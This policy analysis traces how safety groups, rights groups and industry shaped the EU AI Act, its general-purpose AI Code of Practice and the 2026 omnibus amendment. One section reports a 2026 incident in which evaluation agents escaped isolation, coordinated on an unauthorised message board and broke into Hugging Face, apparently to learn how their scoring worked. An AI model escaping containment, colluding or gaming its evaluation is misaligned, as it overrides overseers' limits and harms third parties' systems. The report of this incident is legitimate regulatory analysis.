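The election timetable made an agreement more likely. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs, called 6 December "the last date". The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* noted that there was no time for another trilogue that year and that all sides were under pressure. A deadline pushes both sides to compromise, so it can't explain by itself why the duties stayed binding. It mattered here because the three governments had little to gain if the talks collapsed. They had welcomed the Act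 as a whole in their own paper, and they would have needed a fourth government to block it. Once the chapter affected few companies and offered codes of practice, accepting it was better for them than losing the Act.

There is stronger evidence that safety groups influenced the design of the rules than that they caused the rules to exist. Parliament had adopted Article 28b before Brakel and Uuk published their trilogue demands, and most of the additions they demanded failed. The clearest sign of the groups' influence is the compute threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and points to a widely read July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations as an example. The Presidency's draft used the same number four months later.

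Even this trace has more than one possible source. OpenAI had promoted the July paper on its website, so the idea suited a leading developer as well as safety researchers. The US government had also used a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order on 30 October. Safety groups also disagreed with each other. Bas asked for a narrow top tier with strict duties, partly to relieve smaller developers, while Brakel and Uuk wanted the full duties for every general-purpose system. The final law has the structure Bas proposed, but with a higher threshold and weaker duties.

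### The case that industry won

Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, reads the same events as a retreat. Wang traced the drafts from June 2022 to December 2023 and compared them with company papers and lobbying records. Large American companies lobbied hard in the first year, but Parliament still made its rules stricter. The rules were weakened after European start-ups became involved in mid-2023. Wang argues that the start-ups had better access to their governments, seemed more credible and appealed to the EU's wish for technological independence.

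The final law requires much less than Article 28b would have of companies whose models fall below the limit. Under Article 28b, a company that trained a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit, would have had to assess and reduce risks with independent experts, check its training data for bias, test the model and limit its energy use. Under the final law, it must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. If the model is open source, only the copyright policy and the summary are required. In October 2023, Bas counted seven models above 10^24 operations, so very few could have exceeded the limit at first.

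The explanation fits the Council's change of position better than the tiers. Negotiators were close to a tiered deal in October, before the three governments rejected it. The joint paper opposed tiers, as did Google, BDI and MEDEF, so the division of models into two groups was a compromise these lobbyists had tried to stop. The start-ups and their governments more plausibly secured the codes of practice and the lighter duties. The thesis also overstates how firmly EU lawmakers had resisted American companies, because the Council's Article 4c already gave those companies an easy way to avoid obligations in 2022.

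Without the Act, model makers would have had no AI-specific duties. Compared with that outcome, safety groups came much closer to their goal, and the companies that wanted no chapter on general-purpose models lost. Compared with Article 28b in Parliament's text, industry got most of the duties on smaller developers removed, but fewer of those on the largest developers, which must still assess risks and report incidents. How demanding those duties would be in practice depended on the code of practice, which nobody had yet written.

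### Where rights groups and safety groups agreed

The two kinds of group shared many demands for general-purpose models. Like the Future of Life Institute's paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called for outside assessment before release, the deletion of Article 4c, a strong AI Office, coverage of open-source models and access for independent researchers. It also made the rights groups' demands on impact assessments and complaints. Corporate Europe Observatory defended Article 28b with examples that rights groups used, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, in which thousands of families were accused of fraud partly because of a biased algorithm. Brakel and Uuk listed discrimination and threats to democracy alongside chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

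Bas and the rights groups differed mainly in their priorities. Bas wanted evaluators to test whether a model could deceive people or copy itself without human help, which had little to do with a welfare claimant's complaint. Rights groups cared more about who uses AI on whom. When negotiators announced the deal, Amnesty criticized the EU for having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance", according to ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023).

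Their demands differed on some points. Rights groups wanted to delete the rule that let companies decide for themselves that a system was not high-risk. Brakel and Uuk called self-classification a potential conflict of interest, but proposed adding harm to "society as a whole" to the test for high risk and asked for strong central enforcement if the rule stayed. Rights groups also wanted live facial recognition banned, while Brakel and Uuk cited its planned outside assessment as a model for general-purpose systems.

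The two causes may also have competed for the same concessions. Tudorache said in November that the disputes over foundation models, facial recognition and enforcement were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve them in parallel. They agreed the rules on models first, and Parliament lost most of its bans on police use the next day. Parliament's team may have used up goodwill on models that it later needed for the bans, but there is no public record of such a trade, and the governments' resistance over policing was strong enough to explain the losses by itself.

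## The Code of Practice and enforcement after the AI Act was adopted

The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it does not specify which risks they must test for or who should run the tests. The EU left such details to a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised its drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes the Code as a guide to showing compliance with the Act, but not as conclusive evidence of it.

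To influence the Code of Practice, campaigners had to persuade the small group of experts writing it. The text then needed the approval of the Commission and a board of national representatives. Campaigners could not use their usual methods because there were no amendments to table and Parliament had no vote.

### How thirteen experts wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who could not have financial interests in the outcome. They led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures to reduce it, and how companies should manage it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired the third group. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the fourth. One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre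 for the Governance of AI, the organisation credited with the idea of the compute threshold. AI safety researchers were therefore writing the Code, which no safety group could do with the Act in the trilogues.

Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to IRIS Merlin's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs received 427 submissions before they started writing, then 354 on the first draft of November 2024 and 336 on the second draft of December. The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final version on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The second and third drafts included notes on what respondents had asked for and what the chairs had changed. The public learned far more from these notes than it does during a trilogue, although the notes usually referred to "providers" or "stakeholders" without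 naming them.

The companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report with the German group LobbyControl, argues that these workshops gave them a structural advantage. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were American companies. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Sources told the campaigners that the AI Office never circulated the minutes of the company workshops, despite a commitment to do so. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft, where participants heard that only minor changes were still possible.

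The report also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture had bought Intellera, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as members. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The Commission had not replied to the campaigners' questions by the time the report was published.

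Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the plenaries, but developers could also discuss drafts directly with the drafters in workshops, which was more useful than greater numbers. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) say they think the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process well, but that the process became much less transparent around the time of the third draft.

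### Which risks every signatory must assess

The biggest dispute was over which risks a company must always treat as systemic. In the table, "mandatory" refers to these risks, and "to be considered" refers to risks that a company must examine but decides for itself whether they are systemic.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
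|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control over a model | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory, including election interference | Mandatory, without election interference | Mandatory, including effects on democracy |
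| Disinformation | Mandatory | Only as part of manipulation | Optional | To be considered |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory if illegal | Optional | To be considered |

The risks that safety groups emphasised stayed mandatory throughout. Automated AI research had its own entry in the first draft, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and was later included under loss of control. One reason for this stability may be the selection criteria in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A risk was more likely to qualify if model makers could assess it and if some of them, or scientists, had already shown how. Leading developers were already testing whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

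The third draft removed discrimination from the list of risks. Google and Microsoft had asked national governments for this change, in identical wording, in confidential papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The chairs gave a legal reason in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They had limited the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and thought other laws, including the GDPR, dealt better with the rest.

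Both sides could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which could exclude discrimination, since a small, old model can also rank job applicants unfairly. But the definition also names negative effects on fundamental rights, and a recital mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The digital rights organisation CDT relied on these passages in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The companies got what they had asked for, but their papers do not show that the chairs acted because of them. Safety groups had not asked for the change, and Brakel and Uuk had listed discrimination among their concerns in 2023.

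On 25 March 2025, current and former members of Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Meyer (2025) published the letter in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. The signatories wrote that making these tests voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal, and that narrowing a law through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic". They feared that the makers of politically extreme models could distort elections.

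The Commission said it would reply in due course and declined to take a position until the final draft. Schaake said the chairs looked forward to further discussion with everyone involved. Benifei, who had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, thought there was room for improvement.

He was partly right. Under the final Code, signatories must list possible risks, including those to fundamental rights and society as a whole, with examples such as discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and false content. They then decide which of these are systemic. Four systemic risks remain mandatory and the rest depend on each company's analysis, so Torchio and Goodger go too far when they write that the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. They want the next revision to add discrimination to the mandatory risks. The lawmakers and rights groups regained some of what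 they had lost in the third draft, but not everything they had in the first.

### Outside evaluation before release

Safety groups had asked for outside assessment during the trilogues, but the Act lets makers evaluate their own models. The Code's chairs raised the idea again. Model makers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators and that a requirement could turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory.

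| Version | When outside assessors must be involved before release |
|---|---|
| Second draft | If the company can't show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on sale, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
| Third draft | For every systemic risk identified, from November 2025, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed |
| Final Code | For every systemic risk identified, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed |

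Suppose a company's current model has passed a full assessment and scores 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If its next model scores 60% or less on that test, does no better on general tests and raises no new concerns, the company can skip the outside evaluation of that risk. If the new model scores 75%, the company needs that evaluation. Companies usually release a flagship model because it is better than the last one, so Torchio and Goodger expect outside evaluation to become the norm.

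Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the evaluator requirement survived earlier discussions about removing it. But a company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can still release the model if it takes the added uncertainty into account. Evaluators also can't block a release. Even so, safety groups gained something in the Code that they had lost in the Act, although the Code binds only companies that sign it.

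Companies won more on other points. The final Code dropped the third draft's separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers. On copyright, a duty to check whether datasets bought from others were legal had already become a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. An AI governance specialist at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted far more strongly on copyright than on outside evaluation.

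### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the European developers whose governments had tried to keep binding duties out of the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was the only one of the largest companies to refuse. Its chief lobbyist had said early in 2025 that it would not sign without major changes.

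Model makers could refuse to sign, which gave them a bargaining advantage that no other participant had, because a code that nobody signed would have been useless. One civil society participant described the result as giving companies "enough to get them to sign". The US government added to the pressure by writing to the Commission that April that the draft was too burdensome. The only threat rights groups could make was to leave. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed because they feared the Code would become weaker without them.

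### The Commission's powers and the Hugging Face break-in

The duties on model makers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, or two years later for models already on the market (IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). A 2026 law delayed other parts of the Act, but the Commission's powers over model makers began as planned on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

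The first serious test of these powers arose from events a few weeks before they took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profit evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

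The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. In early December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month.

#### Whether the Act covers tests

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that some lawyers dispute that the Act applies to these incidents at all. They rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

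The exemption is strongest for an unreleased model and offers little protection if the agents ran on one already on sale. The exception for real-world testing is harder to apply. The companies can argue that they designed a closed test and the agents escaped by accident. The Commission can reply that the agents attacked real organisations' servers, which is the kind of harm the exception was meant to keep covered by the law.

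The Code partly supports the Commission. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess risks during development, before a model goes on sale. But a voluntary code can't extend a law to activities that the law excludes.

Torchio and Goodger had pointed to this gap in September 2025, warning that regulators could learn of a dangerous capability too late because a company has to give the AI Office its full report on a model only at release. The third draft would have required signatories to send the AI Office an earlier assessment of each model, soon after giving notice that the model was likely to pass the compute threshold. The assessment would have covered risks during development, such as a model able to undermine its own safeguards. Model makers had complained about the paperwork in an earlier version of this commitment, and the final Code left it out.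 No one can say whether such an assessment would have prevented the break-in, but it might have prompted questions about how the companies contained their tests.

#### Requests to change the rules

The steps reported by early December 2026 all apply the existing law, and it is unclear whether any EU institution has proposed changing the research exemption because of the incidents. The clearest requests for new wording came before the incidents. Torchio and Goodger asked that the next revision of the Code, due by 2027, require interim reports before release and restore protection for whistleblowers. The chairs wanted the Commission to be able to update the Code quickly in an emergency.

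The chairs also asked for changes that would narrow the rules. Their closing statement is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to assess systemic risk, but expected hundreds of models to pass the limit of 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the limit or find a better one, and to increase the AI Office's staff working on the Act to 200.

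The Commission and its AI Office can make these changes themselves, but a change to the research exemption would need the agreement of Parliament and the Council. ChatGPT appeared while Parliament was still writing its position on the AI Act. But the Hugging Face break-in came just after the law amending the Act received final approval, so amending the Act in response would need a new proposal.

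## The 2026 law that amended the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before most of its duties applied. The duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The proposal was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An omnibus is a single proposal that amends existing laws, and the Commission presents such proposals as simplification. A separate proposal in the package would amend the GDPR and other data laws.

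The package put rights groups in the position that companies had held in earlier fights. The duties the groups had campaigned for were already law and would remain so if the package failed, while companies needed a new law to escape or postpone them.

### Consultations but no impact assessment

According to the memorandum attached to its proposal, the European Commission held three public consultations in spring 2025, on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy. They included questions about simplification and drew 718 responses. A call for evidence on the whole package drew 513 more between 16 September and 14 October, and 106 small firms answered a separate questionnaire. Officials also held many bilateral meetings and a "reality check", at which participants described their experience with the rules. The Commission made its proposal five weeks after the call for evidence closed.

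The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options worth comparing. It estimated that they would save between €297 million and €433 million. It also expected the Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, because the amendments did not change the requirements for AI systems. That argument is weak for the proposal to end public registration of some systems. Registration does not change what a system must do, but it helps outsiders notice when a company has wrongly decided that the requirements do not apply to its system.

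EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations including Amnesty, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Commission for relying heavily on reality-check discussions with industry. It also objected that the Commission had not properly used the Advisory Forum, through which the AI Act gives outside groups a formal role. The Commission had still not set up the Forum seven months after applications to join closed in September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

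Anyone could answer the Commission's call for evidence, but the public could not comment on the amendments themselves, or compare them with alternatives, before the Commission adopted them. Some critics overstated this problem. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), for example, suggests that the Commission skipped public consultation.

### The proposal beside industry's papers

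Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares eight changes in the package, three of which concern the AI Act, with papers from technology companies and their associations. By The Good Lobby's count, seven of the eight closely match what the companies wanted.

| Subject | Industry's request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
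| Registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category | DIGITALEUROPE: abolish all mandatory registration and the databases. Dot Europe, another association: no registration if the provider justifies the exemption | No registration of these systems. Other high-risk systems still register |
| Start of the high-risk duties | CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE: wait at least 12 months after standards or similar support are available. Meta: pause the Act | Wait six or twelve months after the Commission confirms that support is available, up to a latest date |
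| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: extend the permission from high-risk systems to all systems and models | Extended to all systems and models |

The law's change to registration almost exactly matches Dot Europe's request. This is stronger evidence that lobbying influenced the law than the match on delay, because the late standards gave officials their own reason to postpone the duties. Even so, officials looking for paperwork to cut could have chosen the registration rule without being lobbied.

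The comparison also starts from what the Commission proposed rather than from industry's full list of requests, which makes industry look more successful. The Commission did not propose abolishing the databases or pausing the whole Act, and it chose a shorter delay for systems in sensitive uses than the associations had wanted. The analysis supports the claim that the proposal moved the law towards industry's position on all three subjects, but not that industry got everything it asked for.

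### The case for delay

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act does not specify how to test accuracy. Technical standards are meant to supply such details, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards were late, and many governments were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would certify products. The Commission argued that applying the requirements on time would raise companies' costs and slow innovation.

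Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for sensitive uses would have started six months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and the duties for AI in products after twelve. Without that confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) advised clients to keep preparing for August 2026, because nobody knew when the Commission would decide or whether the omnibus would pass.

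DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued in February that lawmakers should settle the dates first, to remove the "artificial time pressure" on the debate. Parliament and the Council could then examine whether the Act worked in practice and where to improve it. DIGITALEUROPE therefore saw the delay as a first step towards further changes. EDRi expected the same sequence and objected to it, warning that companies could now use the period before any duty applies to attack that duty.

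EDRi responded to the missing standards by calling for better guidance and more resources for the authorities. That would have helped, but it could hardly have produced finished standards by August. EDRi's argument about what companies could do during the delay is stronger. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The Council of the EU's final text clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but most private uses have no such deadline.

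The 16-month delay for sensitive uses could exempt some systems for much longer. Lawmakers could have avoided this by postponing the duties but keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. Systems first sold during the delay would then have had to comply once it ended.

### What Parliament and the Council agreed on before the talks

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted theirs five days later, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). By the time the trilogue opened, the institutions had agreed on the delay, which Conventus Law called the centrepiece of the proposal, and on the dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

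Parliament and the Council of the EU had also both rejected the proposal to end registration. A four-column trilogue table in a Council document of 8 May shows their positions side by side. Both restored the duty to register but reduced the information companies must provide, and they used almost the same words to explain why registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Either one institution borrowed from the other or both worked from the same draft.

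EDRi wrote that the proposed deletion "did not survive the trilogue negotiations", and that civil society had pushed hard against it. But the table shows that the deletion had failed before the negotiators met. If the campaign made the difference, it did so between November and March, while officials and members of Parliament were still writing their positions. Governments also had a practical reason to want the register, because their authorities have to check companies' exemptions and would often not know which companies had claimed one without registration.

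### Germany and the dispute over machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A contained twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Makers of these products must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. Hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The Commission is supposed to add similar requirements to the rules for those products over time.

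Parliament's negotiators wanted to move product laws from Section A to Section B. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) led the push, and Germany supported it in the Council. German chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose party belongs to the EPP, had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI and argued that sectoral law already covered many of the products. According to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026), he promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the EU's rules.

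The argument has some force, because the maker of an industrial robot already assesses its dangers under machinery law, and a second set of procedures costs money even if it reveals no new dangers. EDRi replied that machinery law is not designed to address bias, opacity or the surveillance of workers. The Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partner, also opposed the change. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, their group in the German parliament wrote to the party's members of the European Parliament the day before the 28 April trilogue, under the heading "VERY URGENT!". The group warned of inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and said that the change would help foreign companies more than European ones.

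On 23 April, Table.Media reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. The trilogue on 28 April ended without a deal after 12 hours (Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026)). The journalist Luca Bertuzzi said the talks broke down at about 2 a.m. over the push to move product laws (quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*).

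On the most disputed point of the omnibus, most governments defended the AI Act's structure, while Parliament's team wanted to loosen it. In the Act's original trilogues, by contrast, rights groups relied on Parliament and lost ground to governments. After the 2024 election, the three groups to the right of the EPP gave it a possible majority without the centre-left. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of those three groups since the election, compared with one in the previous term. The meetings do not show that Meta influenced the position on machinery, which mattered more to manufacturers than to social media companies.

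Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that moved only the machinery law to Section B. The other eleven laws stayed in Section A, but by August 2027 the Commission must adopt measures that limit the AI Act's duties wherever a product law already gives equal or better protection. EDRi attributed the machinery change to intense pressure from industry and Berlin. Germany's influence is plausible, since the Council had refused any concession two weeks earlier. But Parliament's team was making the same demand with or without Berlin, and the ties between Merz's party and the EPP make it hard to separate Germany's influence from Parliament's.

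### The final law

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The two institutions' presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect on 27 July.

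| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2027 for products | After a Commission decision, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of self-exempted systems | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
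| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Required of public bodies and some companies | No change to the duty | Still required, but may reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
| AI in machinery | High-risk requirements apply directly | No change | Requirements to come through machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

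#### What remains of the register

A public entry for a self-exempted system used to have nine items. The final law removed two of them, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The provider must still state what the system is for and which of the Act's exemption conditions it relies on.

Suppose a company sells software that summarises job applications and exempts it as a "preparatory" tool. Under the 2024 law, a campaigner in Spain could have looked up whether the software was on sale there and why the company thought the exemption applied. Under the 2026 law, she can still find the product and the word "preparatory", but she has to find out herself whether it is sold in Spain and what the company's reasoning was. The Commission's proposal would have removed the entry entirely. The company must still keep a record of its reasoning, which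 national authorities can request.

#### Impact assessments

The 2026 law kept the rights impact assessment, which the coalition had won in the AI Act, despite what EDRi described as industry pressure to remove or replace it. The law made a small change to the assessment, allowing an organisation that has already assessed its data processing under the GDPR to refer to the relevant parts of its GDPR assessment or copy them in.

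This saves time where the two assessments overlap, as they do on data security. EDRi worries that organisations will treat the data protection assessment as a complete substitute. For example, if a city uses software to decide which families get a visit from a benefits inspector, its data protection assessment might deal thoroughly with storage and access but barely mention the effect of a wrong accusation on a family. Whether the shortcut matters will depend largely on the template the AI Office must write.

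#### What machinery law must now cover

The Commission has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, as well as the rules on reporting serious incidents. If the Commission writes the new requirements well and on time, protection could end up close to what it was before the amendment.

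The list that the Commission must follow leaves out the AI Act's duties on employers and other deployers, such as telling workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. That supports EDRi's concern about workers more directly than its general point about horizontal rules. Workers keep some protection because the Act's separate list of sensitive uses includes software that monitors them or allocates their tasks according to their behaviour. How that list applies to software built into a machine may be harder to settle.

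The final law also narrows the definition of a safety component, the kind of AI part that can make a product high-risk. Software that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close still counts, but software that only makes the arm work faster does not unless its failure would endanger people. EDRi fears that manufacturers will describe more of their systems as efficiency tools.

### How a new ban entered a simplification law

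The Commission's proposal added no banned practices, but the Council's negotiating position added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers justified the ban by pointing to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude ones. By late April the ban itself was no longer the obstacle to agreement, though Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) listed its details among the main points of contention at the failed trilogue.

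The final wording bans apps made to undress people in photos. It bans a general image generator only if the generator can foreseeably and reproducibly make such images without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. A company with good filters does not break the ban just because one determined user gets past them. The ban also covers organisations that use AI to make such images.

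EDRi agreed that the harm was serious but objected to how the ban was adopted. Under the AI Act, the Commission already reviews the list of bans every year and can propose additions, a procedure that would have allowed proper consultation. EDRi feared that hurried wording would encourage companies to remove lawful sexual content and would harm sex workers. It also complained that the list still had older gaps, such as police use of emotion recognition.

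The ban was easier to support than the coalition's earlier demands because it did not restrict the police or other public authorities, and few companies would defend nudification apps in public. It also made the omnibus harder to reject, because voting against the delay and the machinery exemption now also meant voting against the ban. EDRi warned that a headline ban could make a deregulatory package look protective. There is no evidence that the Council added the ban for that reason, but it had that effect.

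### Scoring the result on registration

Whether a group can claim victory on the register depends on the starting point. On a scale where 100 is the full register of 2024 and 0 is no register of self-exempted systems, the final law falls in between. It dropped two of the nine items, including the provider's explanation, which a critic would most want to read, so 60 is a reasonable illustrative value. The formula from Dür and colleagues, which compares a group's distance from its goal before and after the law, gives these scores.

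| Starting point | Rights groups (want 100) | Companies (want 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law (100) | 0 − 40 = −40 | 100 − 60 = +40 |
| Commission's proposal (0) | 100 − 40 = +60 | 0 − 60 = −60 |

The exact choice of 60 doesn't affect the conclusion, because any outcome between 0 and 100 means that rights groups lost compared with the existing law and gained compared with the proposal. EDRi announced that "one major rollback has been stopped", but then wrote that the outcome was "still not to be celebrated" because the public would know less than under the 2024 law.

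The −40 measures the change for someone who wants to check a company's exemption. The +60 measures how much Parliament and the Council rebuilt after November 2025, regardless of who persuaded them.

The gain compared with the proposal also depends on how extreme the proposal was. If the Commission had proposed the shorter register from the start and Parliament and the Council had accepted it, rights groups would have gained nothing by that measure, but the public would have the same register it has now. An institution that wants to weaken a rule can therefore propose to abolish it and let its opponents celebrate a compromise. There is no sign that the Commission planned this, but EDRi's warning against presenting "limited damage control as victories" applies either way.

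On machinery, however, rights groups lost ground compared with both the 2024 law and the Commission's proposal, which had not moved the machinery law. On the dates, they lost heavily compared with the 2024 law but roughly broke even compared with the proposal, which had included the same latest dates. The fixed dates rule out an earlier start, but they also mean that companies can't hope for a further delay if standards are still missing.

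These results mostly fit the prediction from Dür and colleagues' work that companies gain when the Commission proposes to loosen a law. The decision to keep the register offers some support for the rival idea that rights groups can defend existing rules, but governments had their own reasons to keep it.

### What the August deadline did to the bargaining

In theory, the deadline of 2 August 2026 favoured rights groups, because the full duties for sensitive uses would apply on that day if the talks failed. In June, EDRi therefore asked members of Parliament to reject the whole deal and keep the 2024 text, although the deal was better on registration than the Commission's proposal.

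The threat was weak because no negotiator wanted to carry it out, even though the default outcome without a deal favoured rights groups. Parliament, the Council and the Commission had all accepted the delay. Even Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, did not treat the breakdown of talks in April as a success. She told Reuters that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared properly faced "regulatory chaos".

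Companies were in a weaker position than their success on the delay suggests, because they needed a law in force before August and could not easily hold out for more. DIGITALEUROPE recognized this in February, when it asked for the dates to be settled first and the rest discussed later. After the talks collapsed, IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* asked whether companies should now treat the original deadline as real. A software firm that only needed more time had little reason to risk losing the delay to help machine builders.

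The August deadline gave both sides leverage but also put both under pressure to agree. The EPP and Germany could refuse any deal that lacked concessions on industrial AI, because the governments also needed the delay, but a refusal would have hurt the companies they were trying to help. The Council could offer the delay alone and blame Parliament if no deal was reached, but many governments had not appointed their own authorities and were not ready for August either. A concession on one product law out of twelve is the sort of compromise to expect when both sides need a deal.

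The time pressure continued after the deal. When Parliament voted on 16 June, less than seven weeks remained before the deadline. A member who disliked only the machinery exemption could not remove it without reopening talks with the Council. The law took effect six days before the deadline.

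## The proposal to amend the GDPR

The other main proposal in the November 2025 package, often called the data omnibus, would amend the GDPR, the EU's cookie rules and several laws on data sharing and cybersecurity. Trilogues have not started. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and Parliament plans to settle its own in February 2027. The August 2026 deadline pushed both sides to agree on the AI Act, but the data omnibus has no such deadline, and the GDPR will stay as it is if the talks fail.

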